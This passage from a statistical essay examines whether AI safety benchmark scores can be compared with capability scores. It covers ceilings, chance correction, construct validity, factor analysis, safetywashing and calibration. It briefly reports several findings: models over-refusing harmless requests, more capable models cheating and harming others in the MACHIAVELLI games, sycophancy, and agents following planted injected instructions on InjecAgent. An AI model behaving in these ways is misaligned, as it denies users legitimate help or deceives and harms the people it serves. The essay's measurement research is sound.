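The real ceiling may also differ from 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to a newer coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was later found to have risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions,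 which lowers the ceiling, while others accept incomplete ones. Since only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some broken ones. It is hard to say how many of the remaining 20 points a better programmer could earn.

The top scores on other tests are still well below the maximum. In late October 2026, the best scores Artificial Analysis had measured were 68% on HLE-Diamond (1,000 very hard questions), 46% on FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) and 33% on GDP.pdf (reasoning about long documents).

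### Converged capability, scattered safety

Saturated capability tests can make AI models look about equally capable but very unequally safe. This may be happening in Ulurmak and Kurban's table of ten models, where capability varies much less than resistance to attack. Converting the ranges to log-odds shows how much of that contrast could come from the ceiling on scores.

| Indicator | Lowest | Highest | Range | Range in log-odds |
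|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Resistance to one attempt | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 2.10 |
| Resistance to 100 attempts | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 1.81 |

Resistance to 100 attempts varies about six times as much as capability on the original scale, but only about three times as much in log-odds. The ceiling could explain a good part of the contrast, though not all of it. Resistance to one attempt has a narrower range than resistance to 100 attempts on the original scale, but a wider one in log-odds. This is only a rough check, since the indicators aren't simple pass rates and half of the capability values are estimates.

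Harder tests separate models more clearly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where models carry out scientific research tasks on a computer, GPT-6 Astra scores 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34% and Claude Haiku 5.5 20%, according to Artificial Analysis. Most of the models with downloadable weights score under 10%, so the scores span more than 50 points. When Artificial Analysis moved to its harder set of tests, the leader's advantage over the best model it classes as open-weight grew from 3 points to 12.

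These models are mostly different from Ulurmak and Kurban's ten, and some are small and cheap. But Ulurmak and Kurban's table also includes a small model, Microsoft's Phi-4, which scores just 0.06 below GPT-5.3. A test that barely separates those two is probably too easy to show whether capability has converged. The variation in safety may still be real, but we can't call it unusually large by comparing it with a capability score that hardly varies.

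### What a score of zero skill looks like

On a four-choice test, a model that picks letters at random scores about 25%, so 25% means no skill at all. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) builds this into its equation for benchmark scores, which starts at 1 divided by the number of options instead of at zero. A simple chance correction does the same for a single score:

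$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

Here *s* is the raw score and *c* is the score from guessing. With four options, 25% becomes 0%, 55% becomes 40% and 100% stays at 100%. If a model scores 55% on a four-choice capability test and 50% on a refusal test, its capability score is 5 points higher than its refusal score before the correction and 10 points lower after it.

WMDP has the same chance level, but a right answer lowers the model's safety score. A model that knows nothing about the subject and guesses gets about 25% right, for a safety score of about 75. To score 100, it would have to avoid every right answer, which is nearly impossible without knowing them. If the model scores 90 on MMLU, the chart shows its safety score 15 points below its capability score, even though the test detected no hazardous knowledge.

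On a test that contains only requests a model should refuse, a program that replies "I can't help with that" to everything scores 100%, so getting the maximum score takes no judgment. The chance correction then divides by zero, because *c* = 1. Adding harmless requests, as XSTest does, fixes this. If testers marked the response to each of its 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts as right or wrong and pooled the results, always refusing would score 44% and always complying 56%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the scores for the safe and unsafe prompts, gives both policies 50%.

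### Always answering "unsafe"

Adding harmless items isn't enough if the scoring rule largely ignores them. R-Judge gives a model 571 records of AI agents at work and asks whether each one is safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

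Now take a program that answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply the share of records that are unsafe, written *π*. Putting these into the formula gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so the program scores 1.054/1.527, or 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which derives this baseline, compares it with 21 models. Five score lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

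A comparison of two of the other models shows how little F1 may reveal. The values marked "about" follow from the published figures.

| Source of verdicts | Unsafe records caught | Harmless records recognized | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 100% | 4% | 0.52 | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | about 55% | 97% | 0.76 | 0.702 |

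Llama 3.1 8B labels almost every record unsafe, while o3-mini rarely raises a false alarm but misses nearly half of the unsafe records. Their F1 scores are practically the same, but their balanced accuracy differs, and Llama's is close to what a constant answer would get. Scoring only the harmless records would instead give full marks to a program that always answered "safe".

The F1 baseline also depends on the share of unsafe records. Always answering "unsafe" would score 0.18 if 10% of the records were unsafe and 0.95 if 90% were. Subtracting these scores from a capability score would give a large gap in the first case and little or none in the second, even though the program never reads the records in either case.

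### When full marks are the goal

Ceilings matter less when a test is meant to confirm that failures are rare. Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is good news if models have mastered a valid test. A company choosing a chatbot for teenagers wants every candidate to refuse blunt requests for help with self-harm, and it doesn't need the test to rank them. The test is also worth running after every model passes, because a new model that dropped to 90% would be alarming. A benchmark can therefore work well as a minimum standard even if it is useless for calculating a gap.

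Even a perfect score doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, though. As with repeated attacks, if the failure rate is *p* and trials are independent, the chance of passing all *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Items, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as | Chance of a perfect score for a model that fails once in 1,000 |
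|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 313 | 0.95% | 73% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

SimpleSafetyTests has 100 items. The largest set of tests reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has 2,100, which is still too few to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, even if the model fails none. The paper recommends publishing the upper limit on the failure rate alongside any result with no failures, which costs a laboratory nothing. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the lower limit is no help, because it is always zero when testers see no failures. These limits apply only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker can try other kinds.

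Even after a perfect safety score, the number of harmful replies a widely used model will give can remain very uncertain. One model may give harmful replies to 1% of requests and another to 0.001%. The first still has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 items, and the second is almost certain to get one. Over a million requests, the first would give about 10,000 harmful replies and the second about 10. If both scored 100 for safety and 90 for capability, the gap between safety and capability scores would be 10 points for each model, despite this difference in harmful replies.

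## Whether a safety score measures one attribute

Two models with the same safety score can also fail in different ways. Suppose two models take a capability test and two safety tests. One safety test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, the other measures whether it answers harmless requests that sound alarming, and the safety score is the average of the two.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Safety score | Capability score | Gap |
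|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 | 45 | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| Lenient | 45 | 95 | 70 | 90 | 20 |

Both gaps are 20 points, but the strict model should refuse less and the lenient model should refuse more. The strict model turns away more than half of the harmless requests, while the lenient one helps with more than half of the harmful ones. If both capability scores rise to 95, both gaps grow to 25. The lenient model then becomes more dangerous, because it gives more expert help with the harmful requests it accepts. For the strict model, the change mostly means that users miss out on better answers.

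Two models can have nearly the same average safety score but different strengths. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user, and InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in material it reads. With both scores adjusted so that higher is safer, Llama 3.1 8B got 0.89 on AgentHarm and 0.32 on InjecAgent, while GPT-4o-mini got 0.31 and 0.89. Both average about 0.60. A company whose agent reads email from strangers would do better with GPT-4o-mini. One that worries about misuse by its own customers might prefer Llama, although agents too weak to finish a harmful task also score high on AgentHarm.

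The fourth premise is that the safety score measures one attribute. If it did, two models with the same score would have about the same amount of that attribute, and nobody would need to know which parts of the test each model had failed.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept, or construct, it is said to measure. A construct is usually something nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or a tendency to refuse. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* takes the idea from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Stewart and colleagues, who audited HELM Safety, use a stricter definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because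 heat makes mercury expand. A refusal benchmark would meet it only if models had a real tendency to decline harmful requests and that tendency caused their passes and failures.

Causes of this kind are hard to observe, so researchers usually start with correlations. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks. Tests of the same concept should correlate with one another (convergent validity) and correlate less with tests of other concepts (discriminant validity). For example, a new spelling test's ranking of pupils should be closer to the rankings from older spelling tests than to the ranking from a swimming test. Campbell and Fiske also wanted researchers to look for effects of the testing method, since two tests of different things may correlate only because both are multiple choice.

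### Fifty-six benchmarks, fifty-three models

In September 2026 Desai and colleagues adapted these checks to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, which they ran on 53 models. They labelled each benchmark by what its makers say it measures, using four capability labels, including reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety labels, including refusal, bias and privacy. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the typical one, and four on which scores depended heavily on giving the answer in the right format. For every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' scores.

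Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. Many pairs of benchmarks within refusal, bias, and harmful-text detection had correlations near or below zero. The gap between capability and safety correlations was larger among models released since October 2024 (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so early, weak models don't explain it.

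The capability benchmarks did poorly on the discriminant check, though. On average, a reasoning benchmark agreed with a knowledge benchmark about as well as with another reasoning benchmark. Only the summarization benchmarks were distinct from the rest.

Desai and colleagues got a similar result from individual answers on the 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted an item response model twice, once with a single trait for both benchmarks and once with a separate trait for each. They tested how well each version predicted held-back answers using AUC, the chance that a prediction method rates a randomly chosen passing answer as more likely to pass than a randomly chosen failing one. For pairs with the same label, separate traits raised the AUC by 0.012 for capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. Both improvements are small, but the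 safety benchmarks gained more.

Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to answer fewer harmless ones. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42 when scored so that higher is better on both. The strict and lenient models in the opening example are an extreme case of this pattern. The correlation was weaker among newer models (−0.30) than among older ones (−0.51), which may mean that developers are getting better at teaching models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

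### Format effects and a bias test that measures reasoning

Some agreement between benchmarks comes from how testers ask the questions and mark the answers. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, short answers checked against a key, and longer answers marked by a language model. They used a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks would correlate from whether the pair shared a format and whether it shared a concept. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they divided benchmarks only by whether a language model marked the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer helped predict the correlation.

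The second result is less damaging than it looks, because the regression makes it hard to tell format and concept apart. It covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and nearly all the refusal benchmarks use a language model as judge, while the others don't. The most informative case is the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, the only refusal benchmark in the group scored against an answer key. It clustered with other multiple-choice tests and away from the other refusal tests.

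Bias benchmarks show a format effect more clearly. Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's gender score agreed better with its own race score than with another benchmark's gender score, by an average of 0.72. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, the two gender scores should agree better.

Desai and colleagues also checked whether BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, is correctly labeled as a test of bias. A typical BBQ item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might say "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy's average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The same check confirmed by a wide margin that OR-Bench is correctly labeled as a test of over-refusal, so the method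 doesn't classify every safety test as a capability test. BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark the researchers found in the release materials for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A single benchmark score can also combine different behaviors. Desai and colleagues marked refusals as wrong when they ran WMDP, a benchmark where wrong answers count as safer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. A model that refuses questions it could answer correctly can therefore get the same score as a model that lacks the knowledge to answer them.

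### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Correlations between pairs don't reveal how many attributes a whole set of benchmarks measures. Factor analysis tries to work this out by looking for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for all the correlations at once. Each benchmark has a loading on each factor, which describes how closely its scores follow that factor. With only one factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings:

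$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k$$

If a single factor explains the correlations between benchmarks, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on that factor should have a correlation of 0.72, the product of their loadings. If no set of loadings comes close to reproducing the observed correlations, one factor isn't enough.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied factor analysis to their *θ* estimates for eight safety benchmarks, using the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and two explained 69%. They chose three, which explained 77%.

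| Factor | Benchmarks | How replies get their marks |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01), so a model's strictness doesn't predict its truthfulness. Strictness had a moderate correlation with contextual harm (0.65). Scores on individual benchmarks can also be negatively correlated. AHB, a test of refusing harmful requests, and TruthfulQA had a correlation of −0.56, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

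Fonseca Rivera and colleagues themselves advise caution about the factors' names. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench are both sets of harmful requests, yet the first falls under truthfulness and the second under contextual harm. The factors also line up with the marking methods in the last column. Given what Desai and colleagues found about formats, the third factor may partly reflect the use of an automated search for phrases like "I'm sorry" in place of reading the reply. Different statistical criteria gave either two or three factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the firm result.

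Averaging scores is a problem even when the benchmarks measure only two factors. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are −0.67 and −0.77, so the average of the three correlations is −0.18. Models that score higher on the first two benchmarks tend to score lower on the third, so averaging the scores partly cancels out the differences between models. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores makes all three correlations positive and raises their average to 0.78. The three benchmarks then measure strictness quite well, but a model would earn points for refusing harmless requests, which nobody would call safer. A set of tests can therefore measure a single attribute that people don't want more of.

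For all eight benchmarks, before any reversal, the average correlation was 0.10.

### HarmBench on its own

A defender of safety scores might give up on large averages and rely on one benchmark with a clear purpose. HarmBench is a good candidate. Stewart and colleagues chose it for their audit, published in October 2026, because the other HELM Safety datasets of harmful requests were saturated. They wanted to know whether a single tendency to refuse could explain how 81 models did on 398 items. The items are of three types:

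- 199 standard items, which ask for something harmful directly
- 99 contextual items, which place the request in a longer scenario
- 100 copyright items, which ask for protected text such as song lyrics

They hid a fifth of the answers, fitted item response models to the rest, and measured how well each one predicted the hidden answers. Their main measure was log-loss:

$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

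Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the statistical model gave to the result that occurred. Lower scores are better. Predicting every result correctly with complete certainty scores 0, and giving every answer a 50% chance scores 0.69.

The best version with one dimension had a log-loss of 0.322, which means it assigned the typical hidden answer a probability of about 72%. A version with separate dimensions for standard, contextual and copyright items had a log-loss of 0.258, or a probability of about 77%, and it had the lower log-loss in all five random divisions of the data. A version with seven dimensions, one for each of HarmBench's subject areas, had almost the same log-loss (0.255) as the version with three, so the data rule out one dimension but don't show how many there are.

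Copyright items account for a good part of this. A model's ability to recite a song depends largely on whether it memorized the song in training, which has little to do with declining a dangerous request. The copyright dimension correlated at 0.451 with the standard dimension and 0.603 with the contextual one, while those two correlated at 0.785 with each other. Without the copyright items, two dimensions still predicted better than one, but only by 0.278 to 0.293. A HarmBench score limited to standard and contextual requests would be much closer to measuring one attribute.

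The copyright items make up a quarter of the test, so they can strongly affect the total score. Suppose one model refuses all 298 standard and contextual requests but recites every protected text, while another recites none but complies with 100 of the 298 harmful requests. Both score 75%, and if both have a capability score of 90, both have a gap of 15 points. The first model's gap comes entirely from copyright violations, which are a legal problem for the developer, while the second model's gap could include help with chemical weapons.

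Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. If a single refusal tendency determined the results, two models with the same amount of it should be equally likely to pass any given item, no matter who made them. When the researchers matched models on overall refusal ability, one developer's models were still more likely to pass on 13 items. When they matched models separately for each type of item, this was true of only one item. This fits the idea that the overall score combines several tendencies, but it is weaker evidence than the predictions, because the separate ability estimates can absorb real differences between the developers.

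### Evidence for a single refusal trait

Other researchers have found that refusal looks like one trait. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages covering 18 kinds of harm. The dimension that captured the most variation in answers captured 7.37 times as much as the next, and they required a ratio of 3 to treat the test as one-dimensional. They concluded that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. On another benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

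They also point out that other studies could miss a common trait because models often give different replies to the same prompt, and that randomness can hide it. In a simulation with only one real trait, the first dimension captured 24% of the variation when each model answered each prompt once, and 73% when it answered ten times. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one reply per item.

But randomness probably can't explain their results. Their estimates draw on hundreds of items per benchmark, so much of the noise would average out. Noise also pulls correlations towards zero, so it wouldn't produce a correlation of −0.77. Nor would it make copyright items correlate with each other in a way that helps predict hidden answers.

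The findings are mostly compatible. MultiJail contains only harmful requests, so it can't show whether refusing them conflicts with answering harmless ones. A model that refuses to explain bomb-making probably also refuses to help with fraud, and one score may describe that tendency reasonably well. There is much less reason to expect a safety score to measure a single attribute once it also includes truthfulness, bias or over-refusal.

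### Useful scores without a single trait

A score doesn't have to measure one attribute to be useful. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies by adding up marks for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin color. These signs need not rise and fall together, and no single underlying attribute causes them, but the total still quickly shows which babies need help. Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined safety score can rank models on overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes.

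This is a good reason to keep safety averages, but a much weaker reason to measure the gap between safety and capability scores. If the answers to a test reflect one underlying trait, testers can replace some items with others that measure the same trait, and the score should keep its meaning. The meaning of a composite score depends on the choice of parts and their weights. If refusing harmful requests counts for 80% of the safety score instead of 50%, the strict model in the opening example rises from 70 to 85 and the lenient model falls to 55. With capability at 90, the gap becomes 5 points for the strict model and 35 for the lenient one. Neither weighting is wrong in itself. A company building a public chatbot might prefer the 80% weighting, while a hospital whose staff often ask about overdoses might want more weight on answering harmless questions.

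Someone who uses a composite score can defend its weights by explaining what the score is for. The claim that a model has "less safety than capability" then applies only to those weights, and the same model may have no gap under weights chosen for another purpose.

Low agreement between safety benchmarks also doesn't prove that they are bad. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a median correlation of only 0.22 between its agent-safety benchmarks, and says this is expected when tests target different behaviors. Desai and colleagues add that safety may depend on the task, the user and the setting in a way that reasoning doesn't. On this view, good tests of privacy and refusal should give different results.

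Unreliable tests can lower agreement too. A standard formula in test theory relates the correlation researchers observe to the true one:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

*R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the share of the variation in each score that isn't random error. If the true correlation is 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.6, researchers will see a correlation of only 0.48.

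Low agreement could come from safety having many aspects, from random error or from badly designed tests, and the difference matters a great deal to benchmark makers. The results for BBQ and for scoring formats suggest that design is part of the problem. But for someone who wants to subtract a safety average from a capability average, many aspects would be no more helpful an explanation than error or bad design, because a single score doesn't show which aspect is lacking.

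### Capability averages are composites too

The premise that a score measures one attribute applies to capability scores as well as safety scores. Capability averages come closer to satisfying it, even though they may combine mathematics, programming, medicine and law.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 of its capability benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, every pair was positively correlated, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar figure, 75%, for 156 models on ten benchmarks. For the eight safety benchmarks, the figure was 47%. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different models and methods, and the number of factors can depend on which tests researchers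 include. The safety set includes a test for excessive amounts of the behavior that other tests reward, whereas no capability benchmark in Zhu's set penalizes a model for being too good at mathematics.

A single dimension doesn't capture all the differences in capability between models. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. Three factors predicted the hidden scores somewhat better than one, at least with the simpler prediction methods, which also worked best. Other researchers have chosen one, three or eight capability factors, partly because they used different rules for deciding when to stop adding factors. Ho and colleagues mention an analysis that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness", for models that are strong at coding but weak at mathematics and images. Two models with the same capability average can therefore also have different capability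 profiles, and a gap calculated from that average doesn't show which profile a model has.

The dominant capability factor may not be a single ability either. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of its variation. In an older set of models, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the main factor was largely a proxy for model size. Newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, so their scores rise together even if the skills are separate. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

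## When safety scores rise and fall with capability

Safety scores may rise with capability because newer models tend to be both safer and more capable. They may also rise because the safety test measures capability. The fifth premise is that the safety score measures something distinct from capability. If it doesn't, a model that scores 90 for capability and 70 for safety may have taken two capability tests, the second harder than the first.

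In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on existing safety benchmarks correlated with general capability. They were worried about safetywashing, which means presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model on more data, see its score on a "safety" benchmark rise from 60 to 75, and announce a safer model without having done any safety work. The chat models in the study, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are old now, but anyone can repeat the method on newer ones.

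### From a table of scores to one correlation

The method starts with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including a medical exam, a set of school mathematics problems and MMLU. Ren and colleagues rescaled the scores on each benchmark to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are widely spread.

Next, they reduced each row to a single number, a weighted sum of the model's rescaled scores:

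$$\text{capabilities score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij}$$

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the benchmark's weight. Principal component analysis chooses the weights that spread the models out as much as possible while keeping the sum of the squared weights equal to 1. The resulting sum is the first principal component. Benchmarks whose scores rise and fall with scores on the others get larger weights. In the sample of scores that Ren and colleagues print, the small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scores −7.56 and Mixtral 8x22B scores 4.85, where 0 is the average.

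The first component captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores and 78.3% for 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. These figures mostly reflect how strongly scores on the capability benchmarks correlate with each other. If every pair of 12 benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the first component would capture (1 + 11*r*)/12 of the variation. The average correlation between the benchmarks was 0.675 for chat models, for which the formula gives 70%.

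The last step is to calculate the capabilities correlation, which is the rank correlation between this score and each safety score, with safety scored so that higher is always safer. As a check, Ren and colleagues also correlated the safety scores with the amount of computing power used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. The two correlations were usually close.

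A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the online post that accompanied the paper, asked why a plain average of the capability scores wouldn't be enough. One of the researchers replied that an average would probably give very similar results.

### Which safety benchmarks follow capability

The correlations ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A value of 0.82 here is what Ren and colleagues write as 82%.

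| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Stating a confidence that matches accuracy | 0.20 |
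| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them on HarmBench requests | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Getting hazardous questions wrong | −0.88 |

(The figure for calibration error is its correlation with accuracy on MMLU, the test on which the models stated their confidence.)

Researchers have used QuALITY to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. This work counts as safety research, which is why QuALITY can appear in a list of safety benchmarks, but a model's score on it measures reading comprehension.

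Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 0.40 as low. As examples of high correlations, they cite 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, and an average of 0.675 between their own capability benchmarks. Comparing the safety benchmarks with the second figure makes them look a little more like capability tests than they are, because a benchmark usually correlates better with a combined score, which contains less noise, than with another single benchmark. The first component captured 70.8% of the variation, so a typical capability benchmark in the set must have had a correlation of about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708) with it. ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look like ordinary capability tests by that standard, but Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies, falls short at 0.62.

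A benchmark's name is a poor guide to how closely its scores correlate with capability. BBQ, a bias test, has ambiguous questions, which can't be answered from the text provided, and unambiguous ones, which can. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, while scores on the unambiguous ones had a correlation of 0.77. BBQ's creators included the unambiguous questions only for contrast, but Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind has reported scores on them as a safety result.

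Tests of resistance to attack split in the same way. ANLI, a set of reasoning questions that people wrote to fool language models of about 2019, had a correlation of 0.82 with general ability, whereas the three sets of jailbreaks had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. AdvGLUE, which adds typos and misleading rewording to standard language tasks, had a correlation of 0.66. The same tasks without the attacks had a correlation of 0.62, so adding the attacks did not lower it.

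Moral judgment and moral behavior can also change in opposite directions as models become more capable. ETHICS asks models to judge whether behavior is acceptable, and more capable models do this better. MACHIAVELLI has models play a game in which they can gain by cheating and harming others, and more capable models tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on benchmarks of moral knowledge may generally rise with capability, but they warn against assuming this of any benchmark without measuring it.

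With 26 models, the high correlations are more certain than the low ones. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.81 has a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.91, and one of 0.20 has an interval of about −0.20 to 0.55, which extends well above the cutoff of 0.40. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related.

### How accuracy gets into a calibration score

Calibration shows exactly how capability can enter a safety score. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Users need this to know when to check an answer. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If *c* is the stated confidence and *p*(*c*) is the share of right answers among those given with that confidence, the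 score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\big[(p(c)-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\big[p(c)\,(1-p(c))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

*E* stands for the average over all answers. Only the first part compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. The second part is largest when the model is right half the time and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

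Here are three invented models, each of which states the same confidence for every answer.

| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 60% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| C | 95% | 80% | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.07 |

C has a much better Brier score than A because it answers more questions correctly, even though A is perfectly calibrated and C is off by 15 points. A and B are equally accurate, so the difference between their scores comes entirely from calibration. The Brier score is therefore a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model, but it is misleading when used to compare the calibration of different models.

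Real models showed the same pattern. Across the chat models, Brier score and accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of 0.955. The root mean square calibration error, which is the square root of the first part alone, had the correlation of 0.20 shown in the table above. For image classifiers, the two correlations were 0.985 and 0.15.

A gap calculated from the Brier score would have the same problem. Suppose a developer replaces A with C. The safety score rises from 76 to 93 if the developer reports it as 100 × (1 − Brier score), but falls from 100 to 85 if the developer reports it as 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points.

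Few safety benchmarks separate safety from accuracy this neatly. On TruthfulQA, a model may give a false answer because it repeats a popular myth or because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and the score is the same either way.

### What a high correlation does to a gap

If a safety benchmark and a capability benchmark measure the same ability, the gap between their scores reflects only differences in difficulty and scoring. For example, suppose both measure a single trait, *θ*, and every item follows the item response equation from earlier with a discrimination of 1. Items labeled "capability" have difficulty 0, and items labeled "safety" have difficulty 1.

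| Model's *θ* | "Capability" score | "Safety" score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 50 | 23 |
| 2 | 88 | 73 | 15 |
| 3 | 95 | 88 | 7 |

The gap in this table closes because the model gets better at everything, and the example has no separate safety trait. A reader of the table would wrongly conclude that safety lags but is catching up.

Such a gap can widen or narrow even when the two scores are highly correlated. If a new version of a model goes from 60 to 80 on capability and from 50 to 60 on safety, the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. If safety goes from 30 to 60 instead, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20. Models that followed either path would have a perfect rank correlation between the two scores. Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on the slope, which is the number of points safety gains for each point of capability.

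The slope matters for safetywashing too. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* pointed out that a benchmark is no use for advertising if all models score nearly the same on it, even if the tiny differences correlate closely with capability. One of the researchers agreed that the paper should have explained this.

High correlations also make gaps less reliable. Suppose both scores are standardized, so that each has a variance of 1. Let *r*ₓᵧ be the correlation between them, and let *r*ₓₓ and *r*ᵧᵧ be their reliabilities, the shares of their variation that aren't random error. The variance of the difference between the scores is 2 − 2*r*ₓᵧ. If the errors are independent, random error makes up (1 − *r*ₓₓ) + (1 − *r*ᵧᵧ) of it. The reliability of the difference is whatever share remains:

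$$r_{\text{difference}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(r_{xx}+r_{yy}) - r_{xy}}{1-r_{xy}}$$

With a reliability of 0.9 for both scores, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation between the scores | Reliability of the gap |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0 |

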